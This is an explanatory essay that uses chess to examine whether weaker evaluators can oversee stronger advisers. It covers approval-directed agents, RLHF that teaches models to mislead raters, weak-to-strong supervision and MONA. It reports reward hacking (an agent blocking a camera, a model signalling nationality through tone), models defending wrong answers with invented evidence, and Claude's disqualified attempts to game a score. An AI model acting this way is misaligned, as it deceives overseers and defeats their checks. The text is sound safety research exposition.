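Schut and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far to close the gap from the human side, by teaching AlphaZero's ideas to some of the best players in the world. They first had to find ideas worth teaching. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many lines, and at each step of a line its network holds the position as a long list of numbers. The researchers took a line that AlphaZero preferred and some poorer alternatives. They then looked for a set of weights that, applied to those numbers, gave the preferred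 line the higher total at every step, and they kept as many of the weights as possible at zero. Such a set of weights is what they call a concept. It stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. (Where the point of a plan is to prevent something, they looked for a lower total instead.)

The researchers then tested whether the concepts they found this way could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the moves in the test positions, and trained it on examples of one concept at a time. They kept a concept only if that version then did better on new examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They also dropped concepts that patterns from human games explained as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

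Four grandmasters then took part, three with ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. They first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main lines, but without an explanation in words or a label for the concept. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

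| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Whole-number changes with that average and that pattern of gains and losses cannot have a standard error much below 0.3. This would put the gain less than three standard errors from zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures. The results also come from only four people, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

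Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who saw lines unrelated to the concepts. They did make that comparison for the machine student, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions. It is therefore hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or learned what kind of test they were taking. After a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was wrong, a grandmaster may start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that top players look for unusual ideas anyway. They also divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, which makes it less likely that the second set was easier by design.

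The grandmasters' comments suggest that they had some real understanding of the ideas. The grandmaster who had missed the bishop move to g5 correctly explained, once shown it, why the pawn on h6 would matter. But understanding an idea did not always lead to playing it. Schut and colleagues report in the 2023 version that grandmasters in the last round sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One grandmaster found a move of this kind before the teaching but missed a related one afterwards. In the later position, White was a pawn down and AlphaZero's move was to advance a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster rejected the advance because Black could answer with a rook move that kept the extra pawn, but AlphaZero rated the rook as misplaced there and went on advancing.

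The study showed the grandmasters only lines that AlphaZero rated highly. For a test of judgement, this is a larger gap than the missing comparison group. Without plausible but bad plans mixed in, the study could not measure whether the teaching had made the grandmasters better at rejecting them. Their scores show that they came to agree with AlphaZero more often. That is valuable when AlphaZero is right, as it usually is, but an evaluator also needs to catch the cases where an adviser is wrong.

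### Written reasons for beginners

Grandmasters can learn a lot from a line of moves without any commentary. Beginners presumably need an explanation in words, and *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020) tested whether one helps. Das and Chernova's program takes the engine's move and breaks Stockfish's evaluation into parts, such as the number of legal moves available, the danger to a king, or a pawn with a clear path to promotion. It then turns the parts that count most into a sentence. A second version can also mention that a move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate very soon, which the evaluation does not list separately.

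Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts played simplified endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. In every position White could force a win in fewer than five moves, and players had at most ten moves. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. Das and Chernova compared how well the players did without help and asked them each day whether they thought they had improved.

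| Help given in the middle games | Play without help | Belief in own improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Best move highlighted | No significant gain | No significant difference |
| Best move, with reasons from the engine's evaluation | No significant gain | Higher than with no help on days 1 and 2 |
| Best move, with those reasons plus captures, checks and mates | Better than with no help | Higher than with no help on all three days |

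The group with the fullest reasons also won more often than the group that saw only the highlighted move, although its moves were not significantly better on average. So the right kind of explanation can teach a beginner something that lasts until the next game, whereas highlighting the best move did not do so here. Reasons drawn from the evaluation alone seem to have made players feel that they understood. On the first two days, the players who received them believed they had improved more than the unaided players believed they had, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they played.

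Each group had only about fifteen people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the two groups that received reasons did not differ significantly from each other in their play. Any explanation of why the fuller reasons worked better is therefore a guess. A plausible one is that a beginner can confirm a capture, a check or a mate by looking at the board. With a sentence about king danger or mobility, the beginner has to trust both that the factor is present and that it matters more than everything else in the position, which is the judgement they could not make themselves.

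Das and Chernova also gave only good advice, so their results are about learning to play and don't show whether a beginner given written reasons would have spotted a bad recommendation.

### Who can use an explanation

Outside chess, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) compared experts who received only an AI's prediction with experts who also received a heat map showing which part of the image had led to it. Factory workers checking electronic products for defects and radiologists reading chest X-rays both did better with the heat map. They already knew what a defect or a lesion looks like, so they could judge the highlighted areas for themselves.

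A chess explanation can work the same way for someone with enough skill. A grandmaster who is told that Black's king will be short of defenders once the pawn reaches h6 can picture the attack and test it. A beginner can repeat the explanation but can't check whether the attack works.

*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) studied this link between expertise and trust with an AI system that gave chess advice. People with more expertise trusted the system less. Bayer and colleagues concluded that explanations may be overrated for users who know little about the subject, while experts need them. This is a problem for using explanations as a safeguard, because the people most inclined to trust the advice are also the least able to check the reasons for it.

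An explanation that can be checked helps only if somebody checks it. In the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants made decisions with an AI's suggestion and explanation in front of them, and many spent little time on the explanation. A beginner at chess needs much longer to check an explanation against the opponent's possible replies than to read it, and someone who has to approve many proposals in a day will be tempted to just read it.

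## What happens when an AI is guided by the evaluator's approval

A beginner who reads a stronger player's explanations is judging advice that player has already chosen. When developers use people's ratings to shape an AI's behavior, mistakes in those ratings also affect which moves the AI proposes.

### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a pure form of this arrangement in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on the website Arbital. In it, a person called Hugh oversees an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to bring about a certain outcome.

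In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while Arthur plays the move that Hugh would like best. Christiano uses chess to show the drawback of relying on Hugh's approval, since a good player should make moves that are actually good, even when Hugh doesn't think they are. If Hugh is the beginner offered the Fried Liver Attack, Arthur will keep its knight even if it has worked out that the sacrifice wins.

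Christiano accepts this cost because he expects flaws in approval to do less harm than flaws in an AI's goals. An AI with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and has a reason to hide the problem. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely does mediocre work, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved of actions that conceal it. Hugh can also change his mind, since Arthur consults Hugh's judgement in each new situation.

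Hugh's ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur will drive across, because driving is 99 per cent likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh should rate driving onto an unsafe bridge very badly and needless caution only slightly below the best action. A chess overseer who gives full marks to the best move and none to the rest creates the same problem, because a move that loses a pawn gets the same rating as one that loses the game.

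### Does the weaker party set the limit?

Christiano claims that the less able of Arthur and Hugh limits the quality of these decisions, because Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both. But Arthur is limited by Hugh's ability to recognise good moves, not to find them. Checking a move can be easier than finding it, as with the plans discussed earlier, so Hugh may well recognise good moves that he could not find himself. One chess player reported this experience after judging moves that others had proposed.

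Suppose Arthur can predict Hugh's ratings perfectly. Christiano says that Arthur then does what Hugh would instruct, so Arthur plays at least as well as Hugh. But these are the instructions Hugh would give if he had unlimited patience to consider each move. If he spent an hour on each of 30 legal moves, he would need 30 hours to choose one move and 1,200 hours for a 40-move game. Arthur can act on the predicted ratings immediately, and may therefore play much better than Hugh does in an ordinary game.

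None of this improvement comes from Arthur's skill at chess, which helps only if he can show Hugh something that changes Hugh's rating. In the earlier small game tree, Arthur could show Hugh the checkmate that follows each of Black's replies to the knight offer. Many good sacrifices have no demonstration short enough for Hugh to check, so his rating still depends on his own judgement. The minimum claim is therefore too pessimistic for moves that Hugh can verify and roughly right for many of the others. It can also be too optimistic, because Arthur may search through Hugh's ratings and find his mistakes.

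### Strengthening the overseer

Christiano proposes making Hugh a better judge. Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings, so it can predict those of a hypothetical Hugh with far more time, powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight. Hugh could also rate smaller decisions. In Christiano's chess example, Hugh rates how a program explores the game tree instead of the move it plays. If he can think carefully about each of billions of small choices, the whole system may become much smarter than he is.

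For this to work in chess, Hugh must be able to recognise a good step in a search. A beginner could probably approve of examining a check, but he might make the program ignore every knight sacrifice, just as he ignores them in his own search. Smaller decisions are easier to inspect, but Hugh's misconceptions can still affect them.

Christiano also proposes strengthening Hugh and Arthur together. Arthur could advise Hugh while he rates, help him choose a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. He argues that the process should keep improving if each overseer approves of moving to a stronger one and can recognise a real improvement. In chess, a beginner can recognise a better judge from results and ratings, as Tessa did in the story. Without trustworthy results, choosing a better judge raises the original problem again.

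Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones, but was unsure whether this would require an extremely powerful overseer. He thought the most important open question was whether developers could build such an agent to be intelligent without creating goal-directed behaviour inside it. An Arthur that only maximises ratings might find actions that Hugh rates highly because he misunderstands them. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having Hugh's approval guide Arthur's internal reasoning too, so that Arthur would have no approved reason to look for such mistakes.

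### Why the top-rated move disappoints

Ratings can mislead even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Write Hugh's rating of a move as

Rating = true value + error

and measure everything in pawns. Suppose that 30 moves are equally good and that Hugh's errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one pawn. His rating of a move picked at random is then correct on average. The move he rates highest, however, is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, he overrates that move by about 2.0 pawns.

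| Equally good options that Hugh rates | Average overrating of his favourite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 pawns |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Hugh judges each plan no worse when there are a thousand than when there is one, but more plans give him more chances to greatly overrate one. The amount by which he overrates his top choice grows slowly, and it keeps growing as he adds more plans.

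In this example the errors do no harm, because all the moves are equally good. If the moves differ, choosing by approval can still help. Suppose that their true values are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s, and that Hugh's errors have a standard deviation of e. The share of the favourite's lead over the average move that is real is then, on average,

s² / (s² + e²)

With s at half a pawn and e at one pawn, about one fifth of the best-looking move's apparent advantage is real. Hugh rates the best-looking of 30 moves about 2.3 pawns above average, but it is really about 0.5 pawns above average. Halving his errors would raise the real gain to about 0.7 pawns, and a perfect judge would gain 1.0. A move chosen by noisy approval is therefore worse than it looks, but still better on average than one picked at random.

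Choosing moves by Hugh's approval can do harm if he judges bad moves less accurately than good ones. Suppose there are ten ordinary moves worth 0, which he judges with a standard deviation of half a pawn, and 20 strange moves worth −2, which he judges with a standard deviation of two pawns. His top-rated move will be a strange one about four times in five. Choosing by his ratings loses about 1.6 pawns on average, compared with 1.3 for choosing at random. On his own, Hugh might lose nothing, because habit might keep him from considering the strange moves. In that case, Arthur would play worse than Hugh by searching all 30 moves for the one Hugh rates highest.

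The numbers are invented, but researchers have seen a similar pattern in language models. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues on training against a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings. As the training pushed harder for high predicted ratings, performance measured by a better standard improved at first and then declined.

### Training that misleads the raters

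The errors in these examples arise by accident from Hugh's judgement. A system trained repeatedly on ratings can also learn what makes people give high ones and produce more of it. For example, if a confident tone makes beginners overrate a move, training may make every recommendation sound confident. Such a system can get more approval for a bad move without any intention to deceive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by comparing how well people could judge answers the same models gave before and after RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings described earlier, which usually relies on a reward model.

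Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. A pilot study had found that such evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so during training the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

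| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 points |

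Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. With the reward model made for the reading task, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and failed only on cases that the evaluators rarely tested. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

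The models were small even for 2024, and later criticism has weakened the case that ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore rarely had enough information to find the right answer, and the reward model could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation, though their paper does not mention these restrictions.

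Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to 50 in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result. About a third of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

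The critics did not repeat the study with people, so the finding that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands. It is uncertain how often normal training produces such models, although Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The faulty set-up happens to resemble that of a chess beginner who can judge an adviser's argument only by how convincing it sounds.

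### Chess puzzles with a weak teacher

A strong AI may already know much that its evaluator does not. If so, poor supervision might be enough to bring that knowledge out. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by putting a weak AI in the human's place. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

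One of their tasks was to find the best first move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers.
2. The supervisor labelled another 50,000 puzzles with the moves it thought best, including its mistakes.
3. They trained a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained a model as large as the student on correct answers, to estimate the best the student could do.

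They then tested the models on 5,000 other puzzles and calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. For example, if the supervisor solved 30 per cent of the puzzles, the student 40 per cent and the comparison model 70 per cent, the PGR would be 10/40, or 0.25.

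When student and supervisor were close in size, the student recovered more than 40 per cent of the performance gap in some cases. Students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. On language tasks, such as answering questions about a text, larger students recovered a larger share, and the largest often recovered more than half. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

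The chess models had already seen many games before this training, so Burns and colleagues also tested them on the puzzles without it. Some models trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without the training, though they still outperformed their supervisors.

Burns and colleagues then tried something close to Christiano's plan of strengthening the overseer in stages. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, and the teaching passed through two intermediate models before reaching the final student. The final students did better on chess puzzles than those taught directly by the smallest model, and their accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. The same method helped only a little on the language tasks in early experiments, and not at all in predicting people's preferences. Chess had the most to gain from smaller steps because large gaps between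 teacher and student did the most harm there.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues simulated an overseer who can give correct answers only to easy problems. They trained models on correctly labelled puzzles up to a certain difficulty. Training on even very easy puzzles, rated 800 or below, improved the models' average results, but it did not improve their results on puzzles rated 2000 or above. Reliable supervision on positions a beginner understands may therefore do little for the positions where the beginner most needs help.

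People may still get worse results than these with AI systems that know more than any human. The models' earlier training data included games by players rated at least 1800, so the labels may have drawn out skill the models had already learned from human games. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in positions like those probably in their training data and much worse elsewhere. Human games don't contain the ideas that only a superhuman player has, so weak labels may be less able to draw those out.

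Future systems may also be better at imitating their overseers' mistakes. In the chess experiment, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, perhaps because small models' mistakes are hard to copy. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman system will probably have a good model of human behaviour, which could make it easier to learn what a human would say than what is true. Arthur is designed to learn what a human would say, since it predicts Hugh's ratings. The supervisors in the experiment also named moves themselves and did not judge moves proposed by a stronger player, so the results do not show how much a weak evaluator could gain by recognising good moves it would not have found.

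More recent work shows that better methods can raise the PGR considerably, at least on some tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a test on chat tasks with two small open models. Two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, costing about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.

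The copies of Claude could check each idea against a score based on correct answers, which an evaluator without expertise would not have. They also tried many ideas and kept the best, so the selection effect described above may partly explain the 0.97. Anthropic gives the related explanation that the methods exploited peculiarities of the models and data used. Anthropic also had to disqualify some attempts to game the score, including one in which Claude ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer.

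### Rewarding foresight instead of results

AlphaZero avoided the problem of weak teachers by learning from wins, draws and losses, which no evaluator had to judge. This works in chess because the result is exactly what the players care about. In other tasks, an AI may be able to raise the final score without doing what people want, which is called reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, where an early action that looks harmless allows a later one to raise the score.

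Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. A knight sacrifice on move 8 can receive credit for checkmate on move 30, even if nobody understood the sacrifice. In the same way, an action that disables a check on the system's work can receive credit for the high score that follows. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes this link:

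Ordinary training: maximise the reward now + all expected later rewards

MONA: maximise the reward now + the overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The AI can therefore still learn to pursue long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an AI gains nothing at any step by influencing its own later rewards. It can still gain from making the overseer think better of the current action.

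MONA was tested in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded first for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for a program that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, more thorough tests. Both versions used the same rewards, so MONA's advantage came from not crediting the tests with the program's later success.

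In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, so hiding it in the text increased the model's reward. A monitor penalised any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone. Given an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote favourably about a Welsh applicant's finances and critically about those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as possible without information about nationality.

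In the simplest setting, called Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to one reward. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because this again led to a better result. Overseers must therefore approve an action because the plan seems good to them, not because they have seen it succeed. They don't need to be able to carry out the plan themselves, and Farquhar and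 colleagues expect that plans are easier to evaluate than to produce.

Most of the Camera Dropbox tests used approval calculated from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. In results released with the original work, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases. The agent trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never hacked either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have avoided hacking largely because it had learned to do very little.

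MONA also prevents an AI from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues said that a surprise like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with their method. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for AI systems in early 2025, and recommended it for cases where people can trust neither the final score nor their own ability to detect a hack.

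In chess the final score is trustworthy, so MONA would give up strong moves without improving safety. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but the smallest step in chess is a single move, and a beginner may be unable to judge even that.

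## Choosing between advisers when some may be lying

A beginner who can't judge a single move may still learn something from an adviser's behaviour over a whole game, or from hearing several advisers disagree. Learning from either is harder if some advisers want the beginner to lose. Researchers have proposed ways to study this with chess programs, but the trials so far consist of two games and a few written puzzles, all with human advisers.

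### Friendly and hostile oracles

In their 2020 proposal, Miller and colleagues call the advisers oracles, because they can affect the world only by sending messages. Before the game, the player receives one oracle at random, either a friendly one that wants the player to win or a hostile one that wants the player to lose. Both types are far stronger than the player and the opponent. The player knows how likely each type is, but not which one they have.

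The player, the two oracles and the opponent would be four programs that learn their roles by playing many games. The opponent would train separately so that it never adapts to the oracles. Miller and colleagues wanted this because people would probably first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, which does not change its behaviour when someone gets advice. They would also adjust computing power until the player and the opponent were equally strong without advice, so that any benefit from the oracle would show up in the results. Humans could later replace the player.

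Hostile oracles would be common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player could gain only by choosing when to follow it. Miller and colleagues wanted to find out how likely a friendly oracle must be before the player listens at all. They would find a threshold of 20 per cent more encouraging than one of 40 per cent, because it would mean that even very doubtful advice can be of some use to a player. To check whether the player was listening, the experimenters could ask for a move before showing the advice, then allow only that move or one the oracle had suggested.

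Sometimes a player should follow a probable liar without trying to judge the advice. Suppose there is a prize behind one of N doors, and the oracle knows which door but the player doesn't. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, the door it recommends hides the prize with probability p, while a random guess succeeds with probability 1/N. The player should follow the advice if

p > 1/N

With ten doors, following an oracle that is hostile four times out of five still doubles the player's chance of finding the prize, from 10 to 20 per cent. The hostile oracle can do little harm here because the player would probably have missed it anyway.

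A chess player in a nearly lost position is in a similar situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the player would score an average of 0.02 playing alone, 0.30 following a friendly oracle and 0 following a hostile one. Following the oracle is then worthwhile if the chance that it is friendly is above 7 per cent. In an equal position, where the three scores might be 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the chance must be above 50 per cent. Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid positions like the first, because we learn nothing about how to judge advice from a player who follows it blindly. One of their remedies was a version of Go in which players try to maximise their final score, so that bad advice can nearly always make things worse.

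A friendly oracle must also convince the player that it is friendly. Miller and colleagues point out that perfect play can look very odd to people, as the chess writer John Nunn found when he studied endgames that computers had solved. The oracle may therefore do better to recommend a weaker move that the player will accept. Suppose the player makes a move worth 0.4 whenever they reject the oracle's advice. If the best move is worth 0.9 and they accept it 30 per cent of the time, recommending it gives an average of 0.55. If a plainer move is worth 0.7 and they accept it 90 per cent of the time, recommending it gives 0.67. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) supports this concern, finding that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players and should be adapted to their skill.

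Plain moves don't prove that an oracle is friendly, because a hostile oracle can recommend them too. It has to give some good advice, since a player who sees only bad moves will stop listening. Miller and colleagues noted that mixing good and bad advice is risky for the hostile oracle, because the player may discover the refutation of a bad suggestion before it does any damage, or the good suggestions may lead to a position so strong that the player can win without further help.

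### Yudkowsky's suggestion and Zane's rules

In October 2023 Zane, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, began organising a similar test with human advisers. Zane credited the idea to a Facebook post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people could use AI systems to work out how to make AI safe, even if they couldn't trust the systems' answers. He suggested testing whether advice from three experts helps chess players when two of the experts are lying.

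Zane's plan called for an opponent who could reliably beat the player and three advisers who could reliably beat the opponent. If the player then won, the advice must have helped despite the liars. One reader questioned the need for such a strong opponent. Although a win against a weaker opponent would prove little, a loss would be strong evidence that the liars had done harm.

Zane wanted the advisers to explain their own reasoning or lie about it, so they could not use chess engines. Someone who passes on an engine's move often has to guess why it is good. Zane also did not let the advisers settle disagreements by playing them out, because nobody can test a plan for controlling a superhuman AI somewhere else first to see whether it ends in disaster. Readers replied that this rule would be hard to enforce in chess, because advisers begin playing the game out as soon as one says that a knight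 capture refutes a move and another answers with a queen move that wins.

### The first game

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which Alex played White against Komodo 12, a computer opponent on Chess.com. Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam were the liars. Zane very roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900 on the United States scale, the advisers' at up to 1600, and Komodo's at 1200 to 1300. The rating formula gives Alex an expected score of 0.09 without help, using the midpoints of the ranges for Alex and Komodo. The advisers discussed the moves with Alex in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

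The game began like the Fried Liver Attack, but Black's fifth move avoided the knight sacrifice. The liars knew the opening better than Zane, the honest adviser, and gave good advice to win Alex's trust. White's first big mistake was a pawn advance on move 17, which Adam suggested. Zane wasn't skilled enough to prevent it. Zane considered two replies and thought White would do well after either, but missed the one that Komodo played.

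On move 21, Alex had to choose between moving the queen to d5 and to d3. Zane supported d5. Aphyer also thought d5 was clearly the best move, but invented a danger, warning Alex that the queen might get trapped there and that the suggestion was probably a plot by Zane. Alex chose d3. An engine later showed that d3 was best and that Black could have trapped a queen on d5, so Aphyer's invented warning had saved Alex from a mistake that could have lost the game.

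On move 30, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to f7, which would have led to a simple winning endgame. The others were suspicious because the move seemed to give something away, and Alex moved the queen instead. As Miller and colleagues had expected, an honest adviser had trouble getting a player to accept a good move that looked strange. Rejecting the move didn't matter here, because Komodo was already playing badly. After 37 moves White was winning easily and both liars had resigned.

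Alex then guessed, with 70 per cent confidence, that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Alex had mostly judged the moves and done little to test the advisers, which helps to explain how Alex could play well and still trust the wrong person. The advisers often suggested moves that Alex would not have thought of but could recognise as good. Alex found it much easier to compare the positions that different moves led to than to find the best move alone. Alex also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign and avoided positions that looked risky.

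This supports the idea that people can judge moves they could not have found, but the liars made the task easier than it might have been. Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed too early. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. This was the second risk that Miller and colleagues had described, since the good advice meant to build trust helped Alex reach a position where good advice was no longer needed. Aphyer had won Alex's trust. On one turn, Zane and Adam recommended the same move, Aphyer casually mentioned an alternative, and Alex played it without asking the other two about it.

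Late in the game, Adam suggested moving the king into the corner, and everybody else thought the move was terrible. He felt he couldn't back down, because an honest adviser would not be persuaded by two people who were probably lying, or by a much weaker player. A reader replied that an honest adviser could have stood by the suggestion and still offered an acceptable second choice.

Zane similarly wondered whether it might have been better for honest advisers not to recommend moves such as the pawn push to f7, even when those moves were right, but also thought it risky to help someone by being less than honest with them. Another reader suggested that the adviser could avoid this problem by saying openly which move was best, admitting that it looked suspicious, and recommending a safer one in case the player was unwilling to trust it.

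### The second game

Zane organised another game with a larger skill gap. Max, who was new to chess, played Black against Komodo 10. Chess.com rated Komodo 10 at 1400, which Zane thought was somewhat inflated. The advisers were all rated about 1900 on the same site. Conor was honest, while Blake and Henri were lying. The time limit was again three hours.

Max had trouble with chess notation, the letters and numbers that players use to name moves. This may have caused a mistake on the second move, and on move 15 he advanced the g-pawn when the advisers had told him to advance the h-pawn. But Komodo also played poorly and lost a pawn early on. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed the liars and moved a knight.

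Max made the decisive mistake on move 22. His knight could capture a rook in the corner, but White's queen was attacking his queen. Blake told him to take the rook, and Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the clock and took the rook at once. White then captured Max's queen, a much bigger gain than the rook, and won by checkmate on move 34. Max could have exchanged queens first and taken the rook a move later.

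A single reply refuted Blake's advice, and a beginner with time to look at the board could probably have understood the refutation. Max made this mistake because he was short of time and couldn't give each suggestion even a simple check, not because long plans are hard to check. The advisers also found they could seldom discuss lines longer than a move or two with him. They argued about general strategy instead, where Conor found it harder to show why his suggestions were better.

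After the game, Max was sure that Blake had been lying. He had not realised that there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly picked Henri with 90 per cent confidence. Max had lost his game, though, while Alex had won despite trusting a liar. Which adviser a player trusts matters less than whether the player accepts a bad move at a critical moment. Max may already have suspected Blake by move 22, but he still took the rook.

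Zane said the confusion about notation and the short time limit were confounders that made the result harder to interpret. One reader objected that they belonged in the test, because people who take advice from a much more capable AI will also be confused about basic matters and short of time, and good advisers should anticipate this. If Conor couldn't stop the game to teach notation because Max might have suspected a trick, that would also be worth knowing.

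Others thought the newcomer was too weak a player for the comparison to be useful. They argued that someone who keeps mixing up the squares will lose even if all three advisers are honest, and that nobody would ask a person who had never written a program to make AI safe. The first reader answered that even the best people alive may understand that job about as well as a novice understands programming. Zane replied that people at least know what they want from such a project, whereas Max was confused about the rules.

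A comparison game in which Max had three honest advisers could have settled part of this dispute. If he had lost in the same way, his original loss to Komodo would be weak evidence about the effect of lying. If he had won, the liars would be a more likely explanation for the difference. Neither result could show whether a novice is a good model for humanity, which is a separate question.

### Two written debates

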